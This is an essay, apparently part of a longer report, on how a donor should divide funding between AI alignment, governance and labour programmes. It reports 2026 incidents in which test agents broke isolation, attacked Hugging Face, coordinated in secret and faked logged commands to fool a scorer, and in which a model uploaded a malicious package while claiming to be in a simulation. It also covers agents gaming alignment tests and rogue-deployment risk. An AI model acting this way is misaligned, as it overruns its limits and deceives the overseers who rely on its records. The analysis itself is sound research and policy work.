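The scores also depend on where the donor draws the boundaries of a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to outscore a broad one, such as "global health". A supporter of alignment could exploit this by comparing the most promising and least funded branch of alignment with governance as a whole. If nobody has funded a problem at all, T is zero and the formula makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. To avoid this, 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem already gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search has shown otherwise.

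The forum post *tlevin's quick takes* argues that people overuse the concept of neglectedness and should look directly at a cause's importance and tractability at current margins. This is good advice for a board that already has proposals to consider. If its staff can estimate what a particular $30 million project would achieve, they don't need to estimate the field's total budget first. The three-part test is more useful earlier, when the board is deciding which fields to examine this closely.

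### What counts as existing spending

Now suppose that only $100 million of the $1,000 million for labour is relevant to AI, because the rest pays for general courses that would not help people who lose their jobs to AI. The first new $1 million for labour is then worth 0.10, the same as for alignment. The donor gives $540 million to alignment, $370 million to governance and $90 million to labour, and the last $1 million to each is worth about 0.053. The donor's weights are unchanged, so labour gets money only because the donor counts less of the existing spending.

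This is partly a factual question, so the donor can't settle it by choosing a convenient definition. 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct effort", which is spending by people who are deliberately trying to solve the problem. If other spending has already funded many of the promising approaches, it lowers the tractability score to compensate. Likewise, if the other $900 million helps displaced workers as much as the $100 million does, a donor who leaves it out has to cut labour's weight from 10 to 1. The next $1 million is then worth 0.01 again, and labour gets nothing. The $90 million therefore depends on whether ordinary job training would help people who lose work to AI.

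The AI companies' undisclosed safety budgets create a similar problem for alignment. If the companies spent another $1,000 million on alignment work as useful as the work already counted, the donor's best split would be $267 million for alignment and $733 million for governance. If the extra work only made products more convenient, the best split would still be $600 million for alignment and $400 million for governance. Outsiders would need to know both the companies' budgets and what the research achieved to choose between these splits.

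The donor should also count money that other funders are about to give, because last year's total can make a field look neglected when a large new grant is on its way.

### Diminishing returns

The model assumes that benefit grows logarithmically with spending, so each extra dollar does less good than the one before. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why many fields might follow this curve. He imagines a field with many separate problems, some of which take thousands of times as much work as others. If the hard problems are on average no more valuable than the easy ones, and researchers solve the easiest first, then problems that are ten times harder take ten times the money to solve but add about the same total benefit. Every doubling of resources therefore achieves roughly the same amount.

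Returns can be approximately logarithmic even if researchers don't know which problems are easy. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, they divide their effort equally among 100 problems. After 1,000 units of effort, an extra unit does about a quarter as much good as it did after 200 units, compared with a fifth on a logarithmic curve.

He warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or if one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Both warnings could apply to alignment. The field is young, and some researchers hope that a single method will make very capable systems safe. If they are right, the total value of alignment research may depend more on whether it finds that method than on how many problems it solves.

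The split also depends on the exact shape of the curve. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, perhaps for convenience. It used a gentler curve for GiveWell, which recommends charities working mainly on global health. On that curve, the value of the next dollar is proportional to spending, T, raised to the power of −0.375, so doubling the spending cuts that value by about 23%, compared with 50% on the logarithmic curve. If the donor in the example starts with the same values for the first $1 million but uses the gentler curve, governance gets $692 million and alignment $308 million. Governance starts with the higher value, and on the gentler curve it takes more spending to bring that value down to alignment's.

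### Thresholds and set-up costs

In a new field, the first dollars may do less good than later ones. saulius (2020) reached this conclusion in *A cause can be too neglected* after looking at neglected animal-welfare problems such as the treatment of baitfish. He came to see drawbacks as well as advantages in choosing problems that almost nobody worked on. Newcomers had no earlier knowledge to build on, and a new organisation would consist entirely of beginners. A commenter suggested that neglectedness should depend on the size of the planned investment. A small grant may go entirely on set-up costs, while a larger one could cover them and leave money for further work.

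Political campaigns can have even sharper thresholds, since a bill that falls one vote short changes no law. Suppose a campaign would win with $300 million and achieve nothing with less. A donor who followed the marginal rule mechanically would never start, because the first dollar achieves nothing by itself. The donor should compare the whole campaign with the best other use of $300 million. In the worked example, taking that sum from alignment and other governance work would lose 16.4 units of benefit. If victory is worth more than that, the donor should fund the whole campaign. Giving it $150 million would be worse than either funding it fully or giving it nothing.

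Donors seldom know where such a threshold lies, so each dollar may slightly raise the chance of crossing it. The expected return can then be smooth even though the result is all or nothing. Cotton-Barratt argues that expected returns are often close to logarithmic for a single problem of unknown difficulty. This reasoning applies only if the donor is very unsure where the threshold is. A donor who knows that a testing laboratory needs at least $20 million should not expect $2 million to achieve a tenth as much.

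### Work that depends on other work

Money for one purpose can change the value of money for another, which the example ignores by adding up three separate benefits. Alignment and governance are often connected in this way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that researchers have a 40% chance of developing a reliable test for deception and that governments have an independent 10% chance of requiring developers to use it. If the test prevents harm only when both happen, the chance of success is 4%. Raising the researchers' chance by ten percentage points increases it to 5%, while raising the chance of a legal requirement by ten points increases it to 8%. A donor who scored the two fields separately would miss this difference.

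Spending on one purpose can also reduce the value of spending on another. If two safeguards would each halve the risk of the same accident, the first removes half of the original risk and the second only a quarter. The donor should still equalise marginal values in both cases, but has to recalculate them for every purpose after each large grant.

### How much the weights matter

With weights of 60 and 30, doubling total spending on alignment does twice as much good as doubling total spending on governance. A donor who set both weights at 45 would give alignment $300 million and governance $700 million. A donor who reversed the weights would give governance the whole $1,000 million. Reasonable people could easily disagree this much about the weights, so the formula can't produce a reliable percentage for each field. It is more useful for finding out which disagreements would change the decision.

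The weight on labour is also hard to set because the donor has to compare income with survival. In 80,000 Hours' scoring table, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01% is as good as raising world output by $1 trillion a year or saving 10 million years of healthy life each year. 80,000 Hours calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and says its choice of measures is not fully up to date. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today could use quite different rates and give labour more weight.

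### Splitting a budget under uncertainty

If all the benefits are on one scale, a donor who doubts the weights should use their averages, and has no need to split the money just as a precaution. Someone who thinks 60/30 and 30/60 equally likely should treat both weights as 45, and give alignment $300 million and governance $700 million.

Diminishing returns make splitting worthwhile here. *Concave and convex altruism* gives the simplest case, in which two causes have identical diminishing returns. A donor does more good by giving each cause half the budget than by dividing it unequally. If returns increased instead, the donor should give the whole budget to one cause.

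Open Philanthropy added a different argument for splitting money. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour proven charities for the global poor, another farm animals and a third the prevention of global catastrophes. Karnofsky, then one of the funder's leaders, proposed putting significant resources, though not equal shares, behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

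He acknowledges a strong case against this. A philanthropist whose grant achieves nothing suffers no penalty comparable to the bankruptcy of an investor who loses everything, so putting everything into the worldview with the highest expected value can make sense, even if that worldview is probably wrong.

His first reply relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that in areas such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, once the best opportunities were funded, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does five units of good in the best one and one unit in each of the others. Spreading the money evenly then achieves 14 units, while putting everything into the best worldview achieves 10, because ten times the money only doubles its five units.

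If Karnofsky's guess holds along the whole curve, the marginal rule does better than an even spread. It gives 53% to the best worldview and about 5% to each of the others, for a total of 15.7 units. This result depends heavily on the factor of five. Above a factor of nine, giving everything to the best worldview beats an even spread, and Karnofsky accepts that a difference of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

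Critics think some differences are that large. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* argues that, by Open Philanthropy's own estimates, its campaigns for cage-free hens were perhaps a hundred times better than cash transfers to poor people, even after allowing for weak evidence. At a factor of one hundred, the same calculation gives the best worldview about 99% of the budget. In practice, then, Karnofsky and his critics disagree mostly about whether to take such estimates at face value. He considers the plausible worldviews roughly similar in expected value.

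A second argument for diversification does not require a common scale. Karnofsky imagines people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the rest will give some of it to each person's favourite causes. On his estimate of diminishing returns, the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could achieve, by their own values, by concentrating their giving, while everyone else would gain a great deal.

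Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, relies even more on differences in values. It describes some worldviews as having no obvious shared scale, so Coefficient Giving generally allocates money according to how credible each worldview seems overall, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard. The argument is reasonable for a funder dividing money between animals and humans, but it gives staff little guidance on exact shares, and Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula.

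It also has little bearing on the choice between alignment and governance. Coefficient Giving now names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. Alignment and much of governance belong under catastrophic risk. Donors who disagree about whether to fund alignment or governance mostly disagree about what will work, so they can still use the marginal rule. Labour-market preparation would fit better under global health and wellbeing, where it would compete with cheap ways to help the world's poorest people.

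Small donors have less reason to split their giving. Karnofsky said diversification did not make sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving still says smaller donors may do well to focus on one area. In the worked example, a donor with less than $100 million would likewise give everything to governance, because that sum is too small to bring governance's marginal value down to that of alignment. Once the $1 billion donor has given, though, another $1 million does the same good in either field. A small donor who accepts the large donor's weights can then choose either field, and can do more good only by finding projects the large donor missed.

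### How large the total should be

The rule for dividing a budget doesn't determine how large the budget should be, or how much of it to save for later. Economists have tried to estimate how much society should spend each year to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million, so by their standards, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

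In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. After ten years, AI either causes extinction or does not. The probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is spending per person, N is the population and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, and assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. In the model, a person's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, and future generations have no weight. By the marginal rule, the person spends on safety until another dollar for safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption.

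| Jones's assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

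In the baseline, all this spending reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. More effective spending can make the best budget smaller, as the 80% row shows, because most of the removable risk is gone sooner. High tractability is therefore a reason to fund a field early, but not always a reason to give it more money overall.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks anywhere from zero to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. The best share is zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. For example, if the initial risk were 0.1% and the other baseline values stayed the same, the first dollar spent on safety would do less good than a dollar of consumption.

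For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, more than 150 times what independent funders of AI safety expect to commit in 2026. Adding generous estimates of government and company spending would still leave a very large gap. But the estimate depends on how well the spending works, and Jones assumes that number. No funder has tried to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI safety, so nobody has evidence that spending a year's GDP would remove half, a fifth or almost none of the removable risk. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

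Growiec and Prettner reach a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes. They conclude that society vastly underinvests in AI safety and alignment research. However, their calculation assumes that the payments would make a good outcome certain. A programme that removed only some of the risk would justify spending less.

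Jones's x is a single total, which might pay for alignment research, inspectors or treaty verification. It might not consist of grants. In his Covid comparison, most of the cost was lost output, and a government that slowed AI development through regulation would impose the same kind of cost. The model also takes future income as given, so it leaves out unemployment and any benefit from helping displaced workers.

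Using the model to divide money between alignment and governance would require giving each a separate effect on the risk. Each field's elasticity would be the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more on it. At the best allocation, total spending on the two fields would be in proportion to their elasticities. If 1% more for alignment cut the risk by 0.2% and 1% more for governance cut it by 0.1%, alignment should get two-thirds of the combined total. Jones estimates a single elasticity for all safety spending, typically around 0.2, from his assumptions about effectiveness rather than from data on either field.

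## The argument for funding technical alignment first

The argument for putting technical alignment ahead of every other use of the money has five premises:

1. Advanced AI systems may act against human intentions, with irreversible results.
2. Every other benefit of AI depends on avoiding that.
3. Researchers must have methods for preventing it before the dangerous systems exist.
4. Money from outside the AI companies speeds up the research.
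5. Too few others will pay for it.

If all five claims are true, even a donor who cares mostly about wages or medicine should fund alignment first. In 2026 it became much harder to doubt that AI systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions, but there is still little direct evidence that the results could be irreversible. The claims that everything depends on alignment and that nobody else will pay for it are too strong, but weaker versions are defensible, and they support funding some kinds of alignment research much better than others.

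### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, running commands on a computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

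Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of those may have no solution. Agents stuck on the unsolved exercises looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages and reach the internet through it.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

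The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the exercises. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their results. Fortune (2026) reported a different explanation in July, that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

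Agents often acknowledged in their chains of thought (the text a model produces while working out what to do next) that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated that post as authorisation. A few refused to take part. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, in which the record showed one command while the system ran another. The fakes they found were small tests aimed at the scorer, but these altered the records that human investigators had to rely on.

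Anthropic has reported four incidents in which a configuration error left a Claude model's hacking exercise, built by an outside partner, connected to the real internet. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic at first accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real, then reran the model from points in the transcript. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked anyway, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the model's behaviour reckless and its reasoning biased.

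### How close the incidents came to catastrophe

Neither company reported irreversible harm. OpenAI stopped the runs and locked away the main model's weights, which are its numerical settings. OpenAI's agents cooperated and tampered with records on a scale nobody had documented before, but they did so to pass a test. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight.

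The conditions were also unusual, because the companies had asked the models to hack and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI later found that running the exercises with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software could reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as its four. But an AI system did much of the searching, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four, so there could be others.

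Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the story of machines going rogue distracts from the real problem. She blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the breach, and thinks talk of autonomy conveniently lets the company avoid responsibility while making its models look powerful.

Much of this is fair. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. OpenAI replies that it had tested its isolated environment and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws, though this explanation also serves OpenAI's interests. But the argument for alignment doesn't depend on who was at fault. If well-funded companies make engineering mistakes, it matters a great deal what their models do when a barrier fails, and in these cases many of the models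 carried on.

To cause a catastrophe, agents would also have to keep running after people tried to remove them, and obtain enough resources to do serious damage. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed an early stage of this by examining whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. It expected the robustness to increase substantially in the coming months.

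The incidents should therefore change a donor's estimate of how often AI agents will exceed their authority more than the estimate of how often this will end in disaster. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. These cases show that the July breach was not unique, but estimates of the probability of catastrophe still depend on forecasts about much more capable systems.

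According to OpenAI's account, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and getting onto the internet, in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating, and OpenAI only began stopping the runs on 19 July. This delay is more worrying than the breach itself, because more capable agents might do irreversible damage in less than eight weeks.

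### Whether other benefits depend on alignment

A cure for Alzheimer's disease is worth little to people who die in a catastrophe the following year. This gives any donor a reason to care about alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment should be funded first.

Let V be the value of the future if misaligned AI causes no catastrophe, and let p be the probability that it causes one. If a catastrophe would leave nothing of value, the expected value of the future is (1 − p)V. If p is 5%, a grant that lowers it to 4.99% adds 0.0001V to the expected value. A health or labour grant would have to raise V by about 0.0105% to add the same amount, because there is only a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe that would wipe out the improvement.

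The dependence therefore lowers the value of the other grant by only 5%. Alignment's real advantage is the size of V, which includes everything good in everyone's future. Few labour programmes could improve all of that by 0.01%, but few alignment grants can credibly be expected to lower p by a hundredth of a percentage point either, so the donor still has to compare the two.

Benefits that arrive early don't depend on alignment in the same way. A patient cured in 2028 gains several healthy years even if a catastrophe follows in 2035. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years can mostly ignore such benefits, but someone who expects those systems in thirty years has to take the benefits into account.

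People could also lose everything if someone deliberately misused an obedient AI system, which alignment research would not prevent. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team thought the benefits of AI depended primarily on solving technical alignment. He still considers it critical, but "only one part of the puzzle". The premise therefore supports funding work to prevent catastrophes in general, and alignment has to compete with biosecurity and governance for that money.

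Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which societies made safer by adding layers of protection over time, such as hydrants, building codes, insulated wiring and independent testing laboratories. The comparison is a good reason to fund more than one kind of protection. But people developed many of those layers after fires and electrocutions, which was possible because most of society survived each accident. The comparison is much weaker for an accident that nobody could recover from, and a supporter of alignment can reasonably ask for protection that works before the first one.

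### Whether the methods must come first

If a failure would be irreversible, researchers can't use it to improve their methods. They need to be able to prevent it, or at least detect it in time, before anyone builds a system that could cause it.

The incidents suggest that existing methods can fail in ways developers don't expect. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that its models had problems this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Even after the incidents, one of its new monitoring systems would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

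OpenAI favours what it calls iterative deployment. When it announced its grant to the Alignment Project, it argued that raising capabilities gradually while strengthening safeguards reveals problems early and provides evidence about what works. Some of this has happened. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models always wrote first that the environment was simulated, which was correct in this case, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

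Learning by deployment is sensible as long as developers notice the failures and can undo them. The premise is therefore too strong for alignment as a whole. Developers can correct a chatbot's flattery after release, but they need a reliable way to detect sabotage before they give a very capable agent access to their computer systems. A donor who accepts this should make monitoring and testing a high priority.

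UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* warns that methods that work on current models may stop working as models become more capable and autonomous. This gives donors a reason to fund some theoretical work that doesn't depend on how current models are built, even though its value is harder to judge.

### What outside money has bought

Independent evaluation has produced the clearest results so far. METR's policy is not to take payment from companies for such assessments, so others had to fund its investigators' time at OpenAI. In six days there, the investigators read chains of thought from about 1,300 transcripts and gave an account of the agents' motives that was missing from earlier reports. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents for at least eight weeks. Anthropic found the fourth of those incidents only because it was gathering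 transcripts to share with METR.

METR examined the most capable internal models at four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the *Frontier Risk Report* the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. METR is judging its own work, but outsiders rarely get this much access to companies' internal models.

The companies still control that access. They could withdraw from METR's assessment without anyone announcing it and could remove confidential information from the report. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. More money alone would not solve this problem.

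Outside money also pays for academic research. The Alignment Project divided its £27 million among more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000. Their subjects include game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. The fund also offers computing power and expert support. The funding figures don't show whether any of the research has made AI systems safer.

Training programmes have a similar problem. MATS reports that most of its alumni work in the field, but its figure doesn't separate people the programme brought in from those who would have joined anyway. There is good evidence that outside money buys scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that it makes alignment methods arrive sooner. The second claim is probably the least tested part of the argument.

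### The automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme raised a further doubt about paying for more researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the work to AI agents. Anthropic had already tested agents in April on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that the agents did better than human researchers.

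The August study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of users, power seeking and invented claims. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time. The agents could see their scores on three to five tests, but not the test questions. Chen and colleagues kept another test hidden from the agents to check whether improvements were real.

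They measured progress by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half its gap to 100%. The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures, and their best methods also beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

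For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical safety each spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents did better on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. However, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers had no chance to test and revise their proposals, whereas each result for the agents was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and donors shouldn't either.

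The agents' methods also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These drops passed the study's check on capabilities because the check was too imprecise to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The study also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of those cases, an agent had rerun the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

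The last experiment is the most relevant to future systems. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the score may overstate how well the method would work elsewhere.

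### Money for people and money for computing

The study should make donors less keen to pay people to invent and adjust training methods for problems that already have good tests. Chen and colleagues put the cost of model access at about $4 an hour per agent, and they paid researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. Renting processors for training and testing would cost extra. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results.

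But the agents could only work on failures that people already knew how to measure. People chose the ten failures and inspected examples from every test by hand. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise. They also could not have fixed the behaviour behind the Mythos 5 incident beforehand, because Anthropic had no test for it. As fixes become cheaper to find, the shortage shifts to people who can discover new failures and build tests that a model can't easily exploit.

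Money for computing also becomes more useful, because Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, and studying those failures would take many long, expensive runs. The experiments in the study were cheap. As a rough guide to the cost of longer runs, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation, which OpenAI provided free. At $150 an hour, the labor of three investigators for six eight-hour days would have cost $21,600.

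Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts and found them error-prone. These agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the agents doing the reading were lying. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher would have avoided most of the mistakes, but people could not have read so much material in the time.

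For now, alignment donors should probably move money from routine training experiments to people who build tests, investigators, and computing power for both groups. Computing grants are most useful to people outside AI companies, because a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI already has better access to models and processors than a foundation could buy.

### Will the companies pay anyway?

AI companies have commercial reasons to fund alignment. A business will hesitate to give an agent its passwords if the agent might use them to attack another company. After the July breach, OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to safety and security work, and held back its largest planned training run, at what it describes as significant cost. The companies don't disclose their safety budgets, but a donor would be badly wrong to treat them as close to zero.

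These incentives are strongest for products that customers use. OpenAI had much better protections for ChatGPT users than for the evaluations that went wrong. Part of the difference was legitimate, because the evaluations were meant to show what the models could do with fewer safeguards. But OpenAI didn't monitor those evaluations, even though it could have done so without changing what the models could do.

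A company can investigate its own failures, but not independently. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI agreed to seven questions for the outside investigators, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective or how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from their report to protect its intellectual property. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for such an inquiry, and even less to publish one that embarrasses them.

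AI companies also have less reason to fund research that may pay off only after their current methods have failed. OpenAI has acknowledged that AI companies have no special advantage in many kinds of research, and that independent teams should explore theoretical ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. Even a careful company may also spend less than the public would want on preventing very rare, very large accidents, because its shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit.

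Companies do fund and publish some of this work. Several help pay for The Alignment Project, and Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and the software from the automated-researcher study. A donor should therefore ask what a company would do without the grant. Grants to make chatbots more truthful will often pay for work that a company would have done anyway. This is much less likely for independent investigations, basic theory and tests that could delay a profitable release.

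### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some alignment research makes AI systems more useful, which encourages companies to build more powerful ones. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, now standard in chatbots. The automated researchers could create a similar problem, because someone could use the same cycle of proposing, training and testing to improve a model's hacking ability. Anthropic has released the software for anyone to use.

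Alignment research can also speed up AI by removing a reason for caution. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August while it tested its safeguards. Better safeguards would have let the company start the run sooner. That would be good if the safeguards worked, but if they only appeared to work, the research would have made an accident more likely.

A project helps only if it advances safety by more than it brings the danger forward. If a new monitoring method lets companies deploy a dangerous system one month earlier but saves researchers six months in learning to control it, the researchers are five months better off. A training method that saves them one month but brings the system forward by six would leave them worse off. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but donors can favour projects that mainly find or contain bad behaviour over those that mainly make models more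 capable assistants. They can also ask grantees to delay publishing methods that would be more useful to developers in a hurry than to people trying to control AI.

### Methods that nobody has to use

Technical research reduces risk only if developers use the methods it produces. OpenAI already had software that read its models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

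Supporters of alignment can reply that companies often adopt methods voluntarily once the need is clear. OpenAI, for example, now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its most capable models with access to tools. Researchers can also make adoption more likely by making methods cheaper. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples, so developers would have little reason to reject a similar method because of its cost.

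The reply works best for a few large companies that have just had a public scare. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. Anyone can run an open-source model on their own computers without monitoring, and whether rules could prevent that is a governance question.

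## The argument for funding governance

A monitoring method protects nobody if the person running an AI model can simply leave it out, and this is why some donors would pay for rules before they pay for more alignment research. The argument for putting governance first has four premises:

1. Competition leads companies to adopt too little safety unless rules bind all of them.
2. AI that works as intended can still do enormous harm.
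3. Philanthropic money can change policy.
4. The chance to change it is open now.

The first two are plausible, although the first applies mainly to safeguards that cost companies a lot. The third is the weakest, because donors can show what they funded much more easily than what the funding changed.

### Why companies might do too little

Executives who release a model early get much of the profit and prestige, while the public bears most of the harm if something goes wrong. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (Green-Lowe, 2025) compares this with cars that had no seat belts and children's pyjamas that caught fire. Society would have gained from safer products, but manufacturers had too little reason to make them. Courts only partly correct this, since most victims never sue and most who do get a fraction of what they lost. Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy,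 wants developers to check with someone else before they release a billion-dollar model, such as an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or an employee with whistleblower protection.

Competition makes the problem worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three months of extra testing would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, of which the company would have to pay $50 million. If it delays alone, it loses $100 million in sales to its rivals, so it skips the tests. If a rule makes every company delay, each loses only $20 million, and testing leaves the company $30 million better off. Stronger liability could also work, because a company that expected to pay for more than 10% of the harm would test even if its rivals didn't.

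In a reply to a commenter, Green-Lowe agreed that the industry will adopt most good technical safety ideas soon after researchers invent them. This narrows the premise considerably. Companies don't need a law to make them use a cheap method that also improves their products, but they may need one to make them accept long delays, outside inspections or a decision not to release a model.

Companies could also promise each other to be careful. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 six of them signed a White House agreement on internal controls, board oversight and external audits, which President Trump called "morally binding". Such a promise is least likely to hold when breaking it would be most profitable. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree among themselves, and OpenAI's lobbying that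 summer covered antitrust protection for companies that share information. A government can set a common rule without this difficulty.

No single government can bind every developer, however. Commenters on Green-Lowe's post worried that strict American rules would send investment abroad, or lead American cloud companies to offer Chinese models instead of training their own. He replied that AI companies already pay very high rents to stay near San Francisco. Another commenter pointed out that a company can't escape American law without giving up American customers. Both are good answers to the fear that companies will leave, but neither applies to a foreign developer with no American customers.

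### What remains if alignment succeeds

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the fullest case for the second premise. They argue against an "all or nothing" view, in which people either fail to align AI and permanently lose control, or succeed and then use AI to solve their other problems.

They estimate that the total intellectual work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI can substitute for human researchers, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Legislatures, courts and voters would not speed up nearly as much. As an illustration, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

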